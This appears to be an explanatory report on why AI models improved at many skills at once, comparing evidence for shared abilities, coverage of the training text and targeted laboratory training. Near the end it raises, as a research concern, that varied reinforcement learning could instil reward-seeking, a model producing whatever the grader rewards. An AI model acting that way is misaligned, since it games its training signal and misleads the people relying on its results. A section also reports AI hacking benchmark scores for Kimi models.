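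However, every model in the main experiment was trained on the same mixture of data. A model with a lower loss had generally learned more about exams, stories and arithmetic together, so the matching scores could equally reflect the mixture's coverage of those subjects or shared abilities. Du and colleagues warn that losses on different training collections are not directly comparable.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of models at different points in training, to plot loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions. Switching to a different training collection shifted this relationship substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly. The relationship changed little or not at all when they changed the model size or replaced the standard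 transformer design with Mamba, which processes text very differently.

The loss shows how much a model has learned but not which skills, since those depend on the training data. Equal loss therefore means roughly equal skill only when the training data are the same. This counts against any claim that lower loss brings the same abilities regardless of the text, but not against the narrower claim that abilities come from predicting the text and depend little on the details of the network.

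*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports an exception in which larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones trained on the same data to the same loss. The effect was strongest when the loss was close to its minimum. Du and colleagues reply that today's large models are far from that point, and that the earlier models were fine-tuned for each task, while theirs were only prompted.

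### What happens when code is added or removed

A more direct test of transfer is to change one part of the training data and measure skills that seem unrelated to it. Researchers have mostly used code, partly because it is easy to separate from other text. In an early comparison, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code beat a 13-billion-parameter text-only model on most reasoning tests. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that the smaller model had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion. The extra data alone might explain the result.

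Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, controlled the amount of data more carefully. They trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one comparison, a text-only model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, and a code-first model trained on 200 billion tokens of code followed by 200 billion of mostly ordinary text. The code-first model scored 8.8% higher than the text-only model on reasoning in ordinary language, but was much weaker on facts. A third model, which started with equal amounts of code and text, gained 8.2% on reasoning and about 4% on factual knowledge.

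Petty and colleagues got more mixed results with models of 374 million parameters. They replaced some of the language data with code in one set of experiments and added code to the full language data in another. More code improved arithmetic and the conversion of sentences into formal notation, but it could reduce performance on grammar, word forms and knowledge of the world. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports a similar split in models with a billion parameters. As code's share of the data rose from 25% to 45%, scores on a test of physical common sense fell (a correlation of −0.94), while scores on a test of social reasoning tended to rise (0.51).

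The largest of these experiments is evidence against the idea that code itself improves reasoning. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code from text that mixes code with explanations. They trained some models with the pure code and others without it, replacing it with more of the remaining data. The models trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average, and the gap was largest on the hardest tests.

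Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing some of the mathematical text with more structured examples, which set out subgoals, derivations and checks. The total amount of mathematics stayed the same. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average and programming scores fell by only about 1%. The two changes had nearly opposite effects across the tests:

| Mathematics test | Effect of including pure code | Effect of more structured examples |
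|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% | −6.29% |
| CMath | −3% | −2.00% |
| MathBench | −10.23% | +14.51% |
| College Math | −12.48% | +30.05% |
| MATH (contest problems) | −22.64% | +23.17% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% | +47.78% |

Part of the disagreement with Aryabumi and colleagues comes from what counts as code. Their data included web markup, programming notebooks and question-and-answer pages, which contain a lot of explanation. Zhao and colleagues kept most material of this kind in both versions of their training data, so they measured only what standalone programs add. In their experiment, models learned less mathematics per token from pure code than from the text that replaced it, but they might still learn some mathematics from code.

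In the other direction, including mathematical text raised scores on Codeforces contest problems by 37.11% but lowered scores on a test of predicting what programs do by 17.30%. There was also some evidence that mathematics and code share parts of the models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Leaving out code changed which sub-networks handled some of the mathematics. Together, these studies support transfer between skills that involve similar steps, such as contest mathematics and contest programming, but not a general boost to every skill.

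### Documents that show procedures

Another way to test for shared abilities is to trace a model's answers back to its training data. If a model has learned a procedure for finding slopes, its answer to a slope problem should depend on many documents about finding slopes, while a memorised answer should depend on documents that contain that answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

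Measuring a document's influence exactly would require retraining the model without it, which would take far too much computation. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated how the probability of a given answer would change if the document counted slightly more in training. They ranked 5 million documents by this estimate for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations.

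For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The documents that most influenced reasoning answers often showed how to solve the same kind of problem with different numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or program for calculating a slope.

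These 5 million documents are only a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain worked steps for many of the arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank as influential. The contrast between facts and reasoning was stronger in the larger model. This partly answers the worry about small models, since it shows a model almost 2,000 times the size of the smallest Pythia model relying on general procedures. It doesn't identify the internal components that carry out those procedures.

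The evidence for sharing between skills is weaker. A document that influenced one slope question usually had a similar influence on other slope questions, but its influence mostly didn't correlate across different types of reasoning. The models had learned procedures that worked beyond particular examples, though each procedure seemed specific to one type of problem. The main hint of broader sharing is the source of the influential documents. Pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange appeared among the most influential documents for reasoning questions about ten times as often as chance would predict, and other code sources about twice as often.

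### Predictions

Shared abilities should improve skills that nobody targeted. They should also make models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others, a pattern that studies of a general factor examine. A new skill should need relatively little training of its own, because the model would already have most of its components.

The experiments suggest a more limited version of the shared-ability view, in which skills advance in groups that share procedures. Contest mathematics and contest programming would then reach the top of the human range at about the same time, as they did in July 2026, while physical common sense could lag behind. This is only weak evidence for the view, because laboratories also trained heavily for both contests. It is also hard to predict which skills belong together. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of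 the pretraining data and found that the kinds of task models learned most easily were not necessarily the ones that helped most with code.

Shared abilities should also let later training in one domain improve others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 points compared with training on science alone, but adding mathematics afterwards lowered it by 12.9. Logic and puzzles gained much less from the other domains. Models reached about 30% on the puzzle test after training on puzzles, while training on anything else brought little or no improvement. The researchers suspect that pretraining included too few examples of logic and puzzles, which would mean that transfer depends on how well the pretraining text covers a skill.

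## The case that skills arrive where the training text covers them

A large web crawl contains court rulings, programming tutorials, bilingual hotel websites and solutions to old Olympiad problems. A language model trains on all of them together, while a chess engine trains only on chess. On the coverage explanation, this breadth of training text is the main reason so many skills improved at about the same time. Models learned to pass law exams and write programs within a few years because the web has plenty of text on both, and the two skills need not share any general ability.

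The explanation also predicts that a domain's data share, the fraction of the pretraining text that concerns it, largely determines when models learn it. A model has limited capacity, and training fills it with frequent material first, so models should learn rarer domains only once they are large enough to fit them.

### Rare facts and rare numbers

The clearest early evidence comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by about ten percentage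 points with each tenfold increase in documents.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested for cause and effect by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both versions did badly on questions that had few. The counts of relevant documents are rough, because only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

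Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending BLOOM's trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over $10^{18}$ parameters, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Letting models look up passages in Wikipedia helped far more than making them larger. The estimate assumes that developers would keep the same data and training methods, so it is a poor forecast of later models. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), finds that models still fail on rare facts, specialist subjects and local culture even though scaling has raised their average performance.

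Frequency also affected arithmetic, which is more surprising, since someone who can multiply should manage 23 about as well as 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, differed by more than 20 points between those two numbers. With two worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy at multiplication was 77.6 points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition the gap was 16.8 points. Some of this probably reflects difficulty, because common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easy. Even so, a gap this large suggests that GPT-J relied partly on calculations it had seen.

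Models that connect images with text show the same pattern. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the performance of 34 such models on 4,029 concepts with how often each concept appeared in the training data. Each equal gain in performance required multiplying the data by the same factor. The trend held in a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images, so near-copies in the training data do not explain it.

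Both groups also found that separate data collections resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in each of five text collections, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. If the coverage explanation is right, models from different laboratories should have similar strengths and weaknesses, because they learn from much the same web text.

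### A threshold for learning anything

These trends are averages over many facts and concepts, and a model's knowledge of one domain can appear much more suddenly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how many of the details a model could recall. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. The researchers tested the model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking the continuation.

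In one experiment they trained a small model, with 70 million parameters, on 32 billion tokens. They used the same 320,000 biographies each time and changed only the biographies' share of the training text:

| Biographies' share of the text | Details recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing gets about 0.4%. When biographies made up 25% of the training text, training repeated each one about 250 times and the model still learned almost nothing. At 45%, about 450 repetitions were enough for it to recall most of the details. The extra repetitions do not explain the difference, because when Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained 16 times longer, about 3,000 repetitions of each biography still left the model doing no better than guessing.

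They explain this as a problem of limited space, like packing a small suitcase with the most useful things first. Suppose that facts make up a share $r$ of the training text, and that each fact comes up with probability $p$ within that share. Storing one more bit of information about the facts lowers the model's overall loss by $rp$. Using that bit to predict the rest of the text better lowers the loss by

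$$(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $M$ is the capacity the model already uses for web text, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that describe how the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. A model that makes the best use of its capacity starts to learn the facts only when $rp$ is the larger of the two.

The benefit of learning more about web text shrinks as $M$ grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. A small model therefore spends all its capacity on web text, and a larger one has some to spare for the facts. When the domain is a small part of the data, $1-r$ is close to 1, and the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is

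$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

In a separate experiment, where some biographies were much more common than others, Gu and colleagues measured how this threshold changed with model size. The threshold frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

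This could let the coverage explanation account for many skills arriving together. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If the same exponent applied to these models, the frequency threshold would have fallen by a factor of about 240, so domains whose frequencies differed by up to that factor could have become learnable in a single generation.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from biographies and small models. Larger released models also tend to know about less popular subjects, but the rate differs between model families. When Gu and colleagues used the relationship to guess the size of GPT-4, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

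### How much there is to learn

A domain's share of the text is also only a rough guide to how often each item to be learned appears. Gu and colleagues showed this with a 410-million-parameter model by keeping biographies at 20% of the text and varying how many different ones there were. The model recalled 1.2% of the details when there were 800,000 biographies and 39.8% when there were 720,000. Removing a tenth of the biographies made the remaining ones slightly more frequent, which was enough to take them past the threshold.

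A domain with a few constantly repeated rules should therefore need much less text than one with millions of unconnected facts. Gu and colleagues found thresholds for simple procedures too, but a model could learn a procedure that took up very little of the data. Examples of one task, finding the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99, made up only about one token in 10,000. After seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, a model with 70 million parameters answered 60% of new questions correctly. Always answering "99" would be right only 26% of the time, and there are far too many possible lists to memorise.

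A small model also learned to calculate the slope between two points, getting 60% of new problems right after seeing less than 5% of the possible ones. A model still has to see a procedure often enough to learn it, but it can then handle cases that the text never covered. Facts depend much more on coverage, because learning one person's birthplace doesn't help with anyone else's. This fits what Ruis and colleagues found, which is that models drew on worked examples for reasoning questions and often on documents containing the answer for factual ones.

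### Laws for mixing data

Developers want to know how changing the mixture will affect a model before they pay for a full training run, and several groups have tried to predict this from small experiments. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, modelled the loss on domain $i$ as

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_j t_{ij}\,r_j\right),$$

where $r_j$ is the share of domain $j$ in the training text, and $c_i$, $k_i$ and $t_{ij}$ are constants estimated from the experiments. With $k_i$ positive, a negative $t_{ij}$ means that text from domain $j$ reduces the loss on domain $i$.

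The formula includes both coverage and transfer. If only a domain's own text mattered, $t_{ij}$ would be zero whenever $i$ and $j$ were different domains. If mathematics text also helped with code, the constant for that pair would be negative. Ye and colleagues used the formula to choose a mixture for a billion-parameter model, which did about as well as a model trained on the standard mixture for 48% more steps.

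Such laws predict loss, which is an imperfect guide to skill, and thresholds make the laws less reliable for rare domains. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's results on a rare domain may be of little or no use in predicting a larger model's. If the domain's share of the training data is below the small model's threshold, a slight increase will appear useless, even though a larger model could learn a great deal from it.

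### The same exam in different languages

Giving a model the same exam in several languages keeps the subject matter fixed while the amount of available text changes enormously. OpenAI did this for its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, by machine-translating MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into 26 languages. Some of the scores were:

| Language | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| English | 85.5% |
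| Afrikaans | 84.1% |
| Latvian | 80.9% |
| Swahili | 78.5% |
| Welsh | 77.5% |
| Icelandic | 76.5% |
| Telugu | 62.0% |

English accounts for nearly half of the pages in large web crawls, while Welsh, Swahili, Afrikaans and Telugu each account for far less than a tenth of a percent. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training mixture, so these shares are only a guide to its contents. If every tenfold reduction in text lowered the score by ten points, as it did for BLOOM on trivia, the Welsh score should have been more than 20 points below the English one, but it was only eight points below.

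The likely reason is that a model can learn its chemistry mostly from English and needs only enough Welsh to understand the question. If so, coverage still matters, but it should be measured by the total amount of chemistry text across all languages. The model must also be able to use in one language what it learned in another, which is a form of transfer.

Web share does not explain the differences among rare languages well. Telugu scored 15 points below Welsh and 22 below Afrikaans. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch, fairly closely related to English, and uses the same alphabet, so a model can probably reuse more of what it learned from those languages. Errors in the machine translation may also have lowered some scores more than others.

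Progress between model generations mattered more than language for most of the languages tested. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored 70.1% in English, and GPT-4 beat that score in 24 of the 26 other languages. Lower thresholds in a better model or stronger shared abilities could explain this equally well.

Tests written in the language itself avoid translation errors. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested models on eight tasks in Danish, a language with about six million speakers. The tasks included questions from the Danish citizenship test. GPT-4 and Claude Opus, both general multilingual models, did better than any model built mainly for Danish. Holm and colleagues think multilingual models benefit from facts and linguistic knowledge learned in other languages.

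Danish text did help models of a given size. A Danish-specialised model with about 7 billion parameters matched the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Another, with only 1.1 billion parameters, wrote Danish well but failed on knowledge and comprehension. A model seems able to learn to write a language from a modest amount of text in it, but seems to get much of its knowledge from elsewhere or from greater size.

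### Translation examples on the web

Developers trained general models only to predict text, and the models learned to translate. But the training text contained many translations, which weakens the case that this ability came from transfer. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from Google, and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences, covering at least 44 languages. Languages with more ordinary text in the data also had more translated text, so PaLM got more direct practice at translating the languages that made up a larger share of its data.

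The researchers then trained smaller models with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, which shows that these models depended on examples nobody had deliberately supplied. The drop was smaller in larger models. These may be better at matching up two languages from separate texts in each, or at using the few translations that a filter misses. The experiments were too small to show how much PaLM itself relied on the translated sentences.

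Coverage also helps explain why GPT-3, trained mostly on English, translated better into English than out of it. Writing a language takes more command of it than reading it does, so the amount of ordinary text in each language predicts this difference. The translation examples alone would not, because a pair of sentences gives practice in both directions.

### Removing the hacking material from Kimi

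A removal experiment on a far larger model had only a modest effect. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights publicly by 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that its model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew, and traced the rise to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming material.

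To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
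| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material included | 90.5% |

The version trained with the hacking material scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the version trained without it scored 47.7 points higher, about 83% of the gain. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore came from training on other things, presumably programming above all. Direct coverage alone would not explain this. The removed material did matter for the hardest tasks, since the share the model failed to solve doubled from 9.5% to 19% without it.

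However, the company changed only the later training. It hasn't reported removing hacking material from K3's original pretraining data, and K3 already had considerable hacking ability. NIST, the US standards agency, published a test by American and British government evaluators in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. The Kimi result shows that a model with this background can improve greatly at hacking without much more direct practice. Testing whether a model that had never read about hacking could learn it from ordinary programming would require filtering the pretraining data from the start.

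### Coverage and the dates of reasoning skills

The coverage explanation is strongest for factual knowledge. It partly explains performance in rare languages, where a model needs some text in the language but can also use knowledge learned from other languages. It is worse at predicting when models became good at different kinds of reasoning. Contest mathematics must make up far less of the web than ordinary computer code does, yet models reached the top of both mathematics and programming contests in July 2026.

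Computer use is also hard to classify as well or poorly covered. The web is full of instructions for desktop software, but the Policy Lab estimates that models only reached the level of capable non-specialists that same summer. The skill may still be poorly covered, because web pages describe which menu to open but rarely record every click of someone doing the job. However, unless researchers measure a skill's coverage before they know how models perform, they can explain almost any late skill by calling its coverage poor.

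Coverage is also a less obvious explanation for results that beat the best humans, such as the two AtCoder problems that only OpenAI's system solved. By then, laboratories were also using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which lets a model find and practise solutions that appear nowhere in its training data.

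## The case that laboratories trained for these domains on purpose

According to the shared-ability and coverage explanations, broad progress is a by-product of learning to predict text. According to the third, AI systems improved at exams, programming and mathematics together because laboratories worked on all of them at once.

### The exams that GPT-4 passed

The best-known evidence against this explanation comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company wrote that it "did no specific training" for the professional and academic exams it used to test the model. Even so, some scores rose enormously in a single generation. OpenAI estimated where each model would rank among human test-takers:

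| Test | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | about 40th | about 88th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| AP Calculus BC (school exam) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature (school exam) | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
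| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

OpenAI also compared the finished GPT-4 with the pretrained version, which had not yet been trained on human preferences. The two did equally well on average on the exams' multiple-choice questions, so OpenAI concluded that the exam results came mainly from pretraining.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 on seven standard benchmarks with the best earlier systems, including some that their developers had trained or engineered for a particular benchmark. GPT-4 scored higher on six of the seven. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, while the best earlier system scored 75.2%. If deliberate work on each test had been the main source of progress in 2023, the specialised systems should have stayed ahead more often.

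One of the six wins is weaker evidence than the others. GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, comes with a set of practice problems, and OpenAI included part of that set in GPT-4's pretraining data. GPT-4 scored 92.0%, up from 57.1% for GPT-3.5. Training on the practice problems was legitimate because they are different from the test questions, and OpenAI disclosed it. But it was also training for a chosen domain within what looked like general pretraining.

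The statement about exams is also narrower than it may sound. A developer could give legal textbooks extra weight in the training data and still truthfully say that it had not trained for the bar exam. OpenAI withheld all details of how it built the data set, so outsiders can't tell whether it did anything like this.

GPT-4 made its largest gains in subjects like law and biology, where there is a lot to read, and remained very weak at math and programming contests. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, which is the average score for random guessing, although it scored 60 on the harder AMC 12. By 2023, pretraining had produced expert scores on many exams, but models became good at contest programming only after developers changed how they trained them.

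### Ways of working on a domain

The simplest method is to change the mixture of pretraining text. Meta reported in 2024 that about 25% of the tokens it used to pretrain its Llama 3 models were mathematics and reasoning and 17% were code. Both shares are far higher than in ordinary web pages. Developers can also save selected material for late in training, as the K2-Horizon team did with about one in nine of the tokens it used for next-token training.

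When good material doesn't exist, developers can pay people to produce it. Companies such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor recruit programmers, mathematicians, doctors and lawyers to write problems, worked solutions and marking criteria. Laboratories seldom publish what they spend on this, so the spending is hard to compare with the cost of pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which give the model a task and check the result. For a contest problem, the environment can be little more than the question and the correct answer. For office work, it may have to include a working copy of a program, realistic files and a way to tell whether the model left them in the right state.

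The supply of checkable problems is very uneven across domains. To build a public collection for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) gathered about 685,000 problems in six domains, then removed duplicates, faulty questions and problems that were too easy or too hard. About 79% of the roughly 92,000 left were mathematics or programming. Only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions were kept, partly because the answers were often open-ended and the automatic checks less reliable. A laboratory that wants to train on checkable problems will therefore find most of its ready-made material in mathematics and programming, the two domains where models went on to win the contests.

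### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Cheng and colleagues used a common version of the method, which works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem and writes 16 separate answers, including its reasoning. It chooses each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, a program compares the final result with the known one. In programming, the code has to pass every test. In science, a small language model judges whether the answer agrees with a reference.
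3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for the 16 answers.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.
5. The process repeats with new problems, 512 at a time.

The comparison in step 3 usually takes the form

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four answers are right, $\bar{r}$ is 0.25, so each right answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody has to tell the model which step of its reasoning was good. Over many problems, the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more common.

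When a model's 16 answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Cheng and colleagues therefore discarded problems that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts, and problems that a strong model never solved.

This makes the method depend heavily on what the model can already do. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in a million, the chance is about one in 62,500.

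Even when the method works, a model learns little from each attempt, because a long chain of reasoning is scored with a single 1 or 0. *AI in 2025*, an essay accompanying a yearly review of AI safety research, cites an estimate that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour this way than by imitating worked answers. But nobody needs to know a good solution in advance, as long as a program can check whether a solution is good.

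### How far the gains spread

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training on one domain helps with others. For each of six domains, they trained separate copies of two openly released Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems. The domains were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables and "simulation", which means working out what a program does without running it.

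The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from other domains. It improved at logic, tables and simulation mainly when it trained on them directly. *When Domains Interact* later reported that puzzles also improved mainly with direct training. Copies trained on all six domains together did about as well as copies trained on a single domain, and sometimes better, so there was little sign that the domains interfered with one another.

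Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the difference, because the original models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science. They did not measure how much. Training on other domains helped with easier mathematics and programming tests, but much less with contest problems and hardly at all with ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles.

Some of this spread may not be transfer. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. So when a model improves at mathematics after training on tables, the training may only have brought out an ability the model already had. Their own results on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, support this explanation, because the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one when both had 64 attempts per problem. But the trained model stayed ahead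 on logic-grid puzzles, which suggests that it had learned something new there.

Specialised training could leave large gaps in a model's abilities. Other researchers had built Open-Reasoner-Zero from the same 32-billion-parameter base that Cheng and colleagues used, but trained it mainly on mathematics. It scored 47.5% on the AIME, compared with 34.9% for the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on their full collection. On logic-grid puzzles, which the collection included, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and their model scored 45.2%. Compared with training on an unfiltered set, training on harder mathematics problems raised AIME scores by 5.9 points but lowered scores on a simple programming test by 9.2 points.

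In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly released reasoning models and found that for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains. The training method seemed to matter more than the model's size or design. Models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning usually improved in other domains too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

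They then compared the two methods directly. Starting from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same mathematics problems, they trained one version to imitate a larger model's solutions and another by reinforcement learning on the final answers. Each row shows the average of four tests:

| Tests | Original model | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
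| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

These averages make the spread look larger than it probably was. Most of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitating version improved even more on that test. Without it, reinforcement learning raised the average by 9.5 points, compared with 26.1 points in mathematics. The original model also scored only 10.0 on CoQA, the reading comprehension test on which the much older GPT-3 did well. The two studies scored the test differently, but a result that low suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. Some of its later improvement may have come from learning to do so.

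Huan and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself, so it can improve the model without changing it much. On mathematics problems, it shifted the model's internal activity less than half as far as imitation did. It mostly changed the use of words that steer an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed the use of many words unrelated to the task.

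Both experiments used Qwen models, and the effect of random rewards is much weaker in other model families. The results support some transfer between reasoning skills, especially those that pretraining covered well, but they don't show how large it would be in the leading laboratories' models.

### Why variety might help

Laboratories now train models on many kinds of task at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

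Suppose a laboratory can run 100,000 attempts. If it runs them all in one environment, a trick that works only there gets as much practice as a general habit, such as checking the answer. If it spreads them evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick gets at most 100 attempts, while the habit can still benefit from all 100,000.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the same question, explores the idea with a toy model. Each attempt uses either a general strategy or a skill specific to that environment. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and the model improves at each approach with use. Some of that improvement carries over to similar environments. In simulations, a general strategy that started out rare could still take over if there were enough environments, and a rarer strategy needed more environments. This result assumes that the general strategy has an early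 advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the environment-specific skills. The post presents the idea as a hypothesis that needs testing on real language models.

Both works raise concerns about reward-seeking, a general strategy in which a model works out what the grader will reward and produces it. The same argument applies to abilities that are useful in many tasks, such as arithmetic. Varied training could therefore give models skills that laboratories never aimed for, along with a general habit of reward-seeking.

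There is some direct evidence that rewarding a model for one thing can change other things about it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured features inside a model, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The experiment rewarded only correct answers and changed only the layers after the ones that produce these features, so the features could change only because the model had begun to write different things. Over 20 training steps, features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less so. Training on one skill can affect others in this way, though the experiment doesn't show that the changes are useful elsewhere.

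### Why targeted training was cheap

Supporters of the pretraining explanations can reply that all this targeted work succeeded only because the models had already been pretrained. Cheng and colleagues needed about three days on 160 graphics processors to train each of their final models. The models had already learned language, much of mathematics and several programming languages during pretraining, so they didn't have to learn these by trial and error.

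Pretraining on human examples is not always necessary. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman level at board games by playing only against itself. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, explain why this approach is not yet practical for reasoning in language. A chess program chooses from a few dozen legal moves, and every game ends in a result it can learn from. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so one with random weights would almost never produce a correct solution for training to reinforce.

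Shen and colleagues used chess to measure how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. They trained small language models, with 5 million to a billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally trained them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning.

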